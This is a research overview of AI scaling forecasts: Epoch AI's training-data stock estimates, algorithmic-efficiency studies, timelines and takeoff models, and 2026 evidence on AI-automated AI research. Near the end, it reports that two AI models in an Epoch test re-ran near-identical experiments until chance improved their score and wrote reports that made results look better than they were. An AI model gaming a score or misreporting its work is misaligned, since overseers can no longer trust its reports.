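Epoch AI now started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. With the uncertainties included, the median was 510 trillion and the 95% interval was 130 to 2,100 trillion. Epoch AI judged that 10% to 40% of this was good enough to train on, and that training on the same text several times could be worth three to five times as much data. The middle of those ranges gives an "effective stock" of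 about 400 trillion tokens, which Epoch AI rounded to the order of 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

The 2022 estimate for high-quality text had been about 10 trillion tokens. Two findings from 2023 account for most of the increase. Guilherme Penedo and colleagues filtered and deduplicated Common Crawl to make a dataset of 5 trillion tokens, and models trained on it outperformed models trained on hand-picked sources. The 2022 paper had assumed that about half of good text was curated, which tied the total to the limited supply of books and papers. Dropping that assumption raised the estimate about fivefold. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues then showed that models lose little when trained on the same text several times, which Epoch counted as a further two- to fivefold increase.

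Demand for data was also growing faster. The new version estimated that language datasets grew 2.4-fold a year, or 0.38 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.23 in 2022. The largest datasets held about 10 trillion tokens, so they would have to grow thirtyfold to reach the stock of 300 trillion, which would take 3.9 years at that rate.

That calculation assumes compute-optimal training. If developers used five times the compute-optimal ratio of data to parameters, to make their models cheaper to run, they would exhaust the stock by 2027. At a hundred times the ratio, they would exhaust it by 2025. Meta had trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at about ten times the ratio. A developer who ran short of data could instead train a larger model on the same data. Epoch estimated that this could match the gains from scaling up compute-optimal training by as much as a hundredfold, before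 the gains levelled off. Private messages and closed social media might hold another 2,000 trillion tokens, but using all of them would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. It would also violate people's privacy, and rival companies control the data.

Headlines again used the earliest date. In *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data*, O'Brien (2024) wrote for the Associated Press that text could run out "as early as 2026", which now described the range fairly. Live Science's *AI models could devour all of the internet's written knowledge by 2026* quoted Villalobos as expecting "relative stagnation" if developers used up the data and efficiency stopped improving, though the paper itself described that outcome as unlikely.

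### Training sets since 2024

By January 2025, Elon Musk had claimed that AI developers had exhausted all human data, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said that the world had reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes both claims. In Fortune (2025), Villalobos doubted that anyone at the large AI companies was panicking, but acknowledged that he might not hear about it if they were.

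The sizes that developers have disclosed do not fit Musk's claim:

| Model | Developer | Date | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 3 | Meta | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 trillion |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 33 trillion |

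Qwen3's dataset is about an eighth the size of Epoch's effective stock, but that stock counts repeated passes over the same text. Without repeats, the good text comes to roughly 100 trillion tokens, so Alibaba may have used the equivalent of a third of it.

Developers reached the 2022 paper's estimated limit on high-quality text about when predicted, then went past it. The paper's estimate was 9 trillion words. Meta released Llama 3 within three months of the paper's median date for using up that text, and trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. Qwen3, released a year later, was trained on about 29 trillion words, which is above the top of the paper's range. The comparison is loose, because the 2022 estimate covered English, while newer datasets span many languages and can include synthetic text.

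The largest disclosed dataset grew 2.4-fold from April 2024 to April 2025, matching Epoch's trend, but disclosed sizes then stopped rising. Another year at that pace would have taken the largest to about 86 trillion tokens, but DeepSeek reported "more than 32T" for its V4 models. Epoch AI's table lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, but that figure looks too odd to count as evidence because it is more than six times the entry for a smaller model OpenAI released the same day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish dataset sizes for their strongest models, so the plateau may exist only among developers who do.

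A shortage is only one possible explanation for the plateau, because developers have found other things to train on. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, lists 5.3 terabytes of web and question-answering text and about 16 terabytes of worked mathematics, code reasoning, rewritten documents and similar material. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using stronger open models to generate new synthetic data for a model trained on 8.2 trillion tokens. In 2024 Epoch AI thought synthetic data reliably helped only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. In those fields, a computer can often check the answer and discard the bad text.

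Reinforcement learning needs even less text. The model attempts a task, and training strengthens whatever led to a good result, so the developer needs tasks and a way to score the attempts. *Kimi K2* (2025) combines reinforcement learning with a large system for generating examples of a model using software tools. Moonshot also chose a training algorithm that helps the model learn more from each token.

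Human text has become harder to collect. Jassem (2026) reports in *Creeping AI* that one in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation, so growth of the web no longer measures growth in human writing. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek filtered mass-produced automatic text out of its web data. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports a shortage of Chinese text, which makes up 1.3% of web content, and a government plan to build national datasets by 2028. AI companies have also been buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million copies, according to TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (July 2026). This suggests that ordinary web pages are not as good for training.

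### Learning more from the same text

Researchers now treat limited data as a normal condition of training. The Chinchilla formula assumes that every token is new. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model memorises its training text instead of learning general patterns. The revised formula predicts that repeating data helps only up to a point, after which it does harm and developers should use extra compute for a larger model. A survey, *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), gives the compatible advice that developers who are short of data should make more passes through it until the gains level off, before adding parameters.

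That point depends partly on weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. The best setting for scarce data is about ten times the usual one, so developers who kept the usual setting would have underestimated how often they could reuse text.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) converts each reused or derived token into an equivalent amount of fresh text, so that one formula covers both plentiful and scarce data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) assumes fixed data and unlimited compute, and estimates the lowest loss a method could reach. Combining several models works better than training a single one, and training a model on its own output can also help. All these methods use extra compute to make up for missing text, which suits developers whose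 compute is growing fivefold a year.

The 2022 forecast for high-quality text was wrong even though its condition, that trends continue, was met. Demand grew at least as fast as Villalobos and colleagues had projected, for long enough to show that their estimate of the supply was too low. Better filtering could count as the kind of advance they had excluded, but the estimate left out most of the usable web pages that already existed in 2022. The condition matters more for the later dates. If developers keep their datasets near 35 trillion tokens and spend the extra compute on synthetic data and reinforcement learning, much of the public web will still be unused at the end of 2028, and Epoch's estimate of its size will remain untested.

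## Algorithmic progress, and the first timelines and takeoff models

Better training methods can make up for a shortage of compute or text. Their contribution is hard to measure because no datasheet lists an algorithm's efficiency. When Epoch started, the usual estimate came from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They rebuilt 15 popular image-recognition models and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. Between 2012 and 2019 that amount fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Epoch used the study's 1.7-fold yearly gain in its formula for the longest useful training run.

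### What drove progress in image recognition

The 16-month figure depends on the choice of AlexNet's accuracy as the target. If the target is easy, an old model can reach it with a little more compute, and better algorithms seem to have added little. If the target is very hard, an old model might never reach it, and algorithms get nearly all the credit. In December 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, tried to avoid choosing a target. They fitted one formula to the published results of more than a hundred models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs:

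accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. C is effective compute and D is effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. The formula expresses compute and data as multiples of AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and 1.28 million images. The year terms represent algorithmic progress by letting a newer model get more out of the same compute and images.

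For AlexNet, the year terms and logarithms are all zero, so the predicted accuracy is σ(0.889) × σ(1.783), or 0.71 × 0.86, which is 61%. AlexNet's real score was about 63%. Because the formula multiplies the two curves, too little of either input limits accuracy. With AlexNet's images and 2012 methods, the data factor stays at 0.86, so accuracy could not exceed 86% with any amount of compute.

Because of that ceiling, measuring progress against a fixed accuracy target is misleading. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy had halved every 7.7 months. The halving time was 6.7 months for 80%, 5.4 months for 84% and 0.7 months for 88%.

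The rate of progress follows from the coefficients. Doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107, to C, and each year of better algorithms adds 0.159. Algorithms therefore take 0.107/0.159 = 0.67 years, about eight months, to contribute as much as a doubling of compute. To measure the uncertainty, Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many random resamples of their data (bootstrapping). The average doubling time was nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. Algorithmic efficiency therefore grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a plausible range of 1.4-fold to tenfold. Cotra had assumed a halving time of two to three years, which is almost entirely outside the interval.

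The 16 months that Hernandez and Brown measured lies inside that range. Erdil and Besiroglu thought their own figure was shorter partly because AlexNet's accuracy is a low target, but their calculation gives less than eight months even for a target of 60%. They also suggested that old models rebuilt with modern software libraries benefit from improvements the comparison is meant to detect. This is doubtful too, because both studies counted operations, and a faster library mostly shortens the running time without changing that count. The gap remains unexplained, although it could easily be chance.

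The gain in accuracy also had to be divided among algorithms, compute and data. Because the formula is curved, each factor's share depends on the order in which the factors change. For a 2020 model that uses the same images as AlexNet and a thousand times the compute, the formula predicts an accuracy of 84%, up from 61%. If algorithms improve first, they add 17.7 points and compute adds 5.7. If compute grows first, it adds 14.3 points and algorithms add 9.1. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over every possible order, which here gives algorithms 13.4 points and compute 10.

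Erdil and Besiroglu did the same with three factors, which can change in six orders. Between AlexNet and ViT-H/14, a large image model that Google released in 2020, they attributed 43.7% of the improvement to algorithms, 44.4% to compute and 11.9% to data. The share for algorithms ranged from 25% to 71% across the pairs of models they compared, and was higher for early progress. Epoch AI summarised the overall split as 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. Katja Grace had found a similar pattern for other kinds of software in 2013, with gains from algorithms in six fields roughly half to fully as large as gains from hardware.

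Most of the algorithmic gain came from using compute more efficiently. For ViT-H/14, compute-saving improvements accounted for 38.3% of the total gain and data-saving ones for 5.4%. Data efficiency grew by an estimated 38% a year, against 101% for compute efficiency (both are continuous rates), but the interval for data ran from −47% to 134%. The study therefore could not detect data-saving progress, but it did not show that there was little of it.

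The dataset was also small, and most of its models came from the later years. Several very different sets of coefficients fitted the data almost equally well, and in 2% to 5% of the resamples one of the alternatives fitted best. Erdil and Besiroglu had to add a mild assumption that the coefficients were near zero, because the data terms otherwise sometimes took unrealistic values. They assumed a constant rate of progress because they lacked data, and warned readers not to conclude that the real rate had been constant.

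### Language models and the effect of scale

In 2024 Anson Ho and others at Epoch applied the approach to language models. They estimated from hundreds of models published between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months. Over that period, algorithms had become about 22,000 times as efficient.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for those gains in experiments. They took a small transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, and replaced its newer components with older ones to see how much extra compute it needed. Most of the newer components saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient, including the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time.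 Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times, so the improvements overlap. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they could not test, the total gain stayed below 100 times.

The missing gains appear to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target became harder. Extrapolating this trend to about 10²² FLOP, the typical compute of a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage. At that scale, adopting Chinchilla's split between model size and data contributes another 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The transformer and the Chinchilla split account for 88% of this total on a logarithmic scale, and both help much more in large training runs.

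The 3,360 figure is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope of the LSTM trend would change it a lot. The evidence that the gap between the two designs is growing is stronger than the evidence for its size in 2023.

It also creates a problem for the idea of effective compute, which treats compute and efficiency as growing independently. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. If developers train them with more compute every year, their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it does not grow relative to ordinary transformers, because that advantage stays at about twofold. Measured algorithmic progress can therefore partly reflect increased spending on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers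 an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps a developer only once the developer has enough training compute to exploit it.

Estimates for recent models are nonetheless higher. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed the results of many tests on a single capability scale, then separated out the part of the trend that extra compute could explain. From the remainder, they estimated that reaching a given capability took about six times less training compute each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a much higher rate by tracking the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute.

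| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image recognition since 2012 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Epoch, 2024 | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Language models, 2012–2023, rebuilt from experiments | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
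| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models on many tests | 6-fold | 5 months |
| MIRI, 2025 | Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |

The last row includes post-training, the refinement of a model after it has learned from text, and describes companies catching up with the leaders. These companies can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's output, which makes matching an existing model cheaper than being first. "Algorithmic" is also a loose word for what all these studies measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the savings come from better data as well as better algorithms.

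Jared Kaplan, whose team published the 2020 scaling laws and who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that set new records, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports his explanation that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, though it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

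How far this departs from the even split of 2022 depends on how fast compute grows. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and training compute grows fivefold, Epoch's figure for the general trend, the two contribute about equally. But a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is only 40 times as large as that of Google's PaLM in April 2022, which implies growth of 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a sixfold gain in efficiency would account for about 70% of the growth in effective compute. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish added that outsiders usually overestimate the compute behind its models. If that error has grown over time, estimates based on outside figures have attributed gains to compute that came from better methods.

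Kaplan's figures also show that the older measures miss some progress. As Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), the loss after the first stage of training, on text, doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Epoch's 2024 study looked only at the first stage, so it would have missed this improvement.

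### From growth rates to dates

Epoch's early work on timelines included a fix to Laplace's rule of succession, a basic forecasting tool. After S events in T trials, the rule gives a chance of (S + 1)/(T + 2) that an event will occur in the next trial. When there are no natural trials, the answer depends on how time is divided into them. For a region that has had no earthquake for a decade, the chance of another decade without one is 2/3 if the decade counts as one trial, but 11/21 if each year does.

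Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, treated events as arriving at an unknown rate and chose a starting assumption that does not depend on the unit of time. If the observation period is fixed in advance, the chance of no event in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^−(S+1), where T is the number of years observed and S is the number of events in that period. For something that has never happened, the formula gives an even chance that it will happen in the next T years. Counting from 1956, when AI research got its name, a forecaster using this rule in 2022 would have given even odds of transformative AI by 2088. Sevilla and Erdil warned that the rule gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is short.

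In January 2023 Keith Wynroe, David Atkinson and Sevilla reviewed the main timelines models for Epoch. Models based on the inputs to AI gave earlier dates than models based on historical base rates. Cotra's biological anchors, which the Epoch team found the most convincing input-based model, had a median of about 2052. Tom Davidson's refinement of the Laplace approach had a median after 2100. Forecasts based on judgement were mostly closer to Cotra's, and often earlier.

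Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, also built a model of takeoff, and Epoch helped turn it into an interactive website where visitors could change the assumptions. The model extends the biological anchors method with a feedback loop. Developers train a larger AI, which can do more of the tasks in the economy, including some of the research on chips and algorithms. This speeds up that research, so effective compute grows faster and the next AI can do even more tasks.

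The user sets how much effective compute AI would need to do all cognitive tasks. Davidson's best guess was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The user also sets how much less compute AI would need to do 20% of those tasks, which Davidson put at about four orders of magnitude less. Other inputs set how quickly spending rises, how much progress extra research produces, and how much the tasks still done by humans slow down the automated ones. Davidson gave a roughly 50% chance that AI would go from 20% to 100% of tasks in under three years, and a 25% chance that it would take less than a year.

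The size of the gap is one of the most influential guesses. If effective compute grew by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, it would take almost six years to cross the gap without any feedback. If compute grew fivefold and efficiency sixfold each year, it would take 2.7 years.

Whether the loop could keep accelerating on software alone depends on what Davidson calls r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If r is above 1, each improvement speeds up research enough to bring the next one sooner, even with a fixed stock of chips. Gains that depend on scale would inflate estimates of r, because past algorithms benefited from growing compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but expects the effect to be small. In a hypothetical example, a company's new methods look 3.3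 times as efficient as last year's when tested at this year's larger scale, and 2.5 times as efficient when tested at last year's scale. Compute grows much less in a year than it did over the decade that Gundlach and colleagues studied, so recent measurements should be less biased.

### AI doing AI research in 2026

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) provides some direct evidence about the loop. Epoch asked two AI models to invent a training method, gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time, and compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and seems to have copied older work to do so. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance gave them a better score, and their reports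 made the results look better than they were. Newer models that already knew the human method still did not fully match it.

A month later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They relied most on a report by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding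 up further.

Epoch's test and METR's estimate are compatible. Epoch gave the models a whole research project, while METR looked at a company whose human researchers choose the questions and check the answers. In Davidson's model, AI speeds up research long before it can do all of it, so a failure to invent a method unaided is weak evidence about whether the loop has started. It is evidence against full automation arriving very soon, although that is still possible given the newer models' better scores.

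METR's 80% is the weaker part of the forecast. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling research labour alone would speed up progress 1.46-fold, and a full doubling would also need twice the compute for experiments. Since faster researchers give a company a reason to buy that compute, Tadepalli argues that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, or roughly 2^0.8. If AI's share is below half, the speed-up would be less than 2^0.5, or 1.4-fold.
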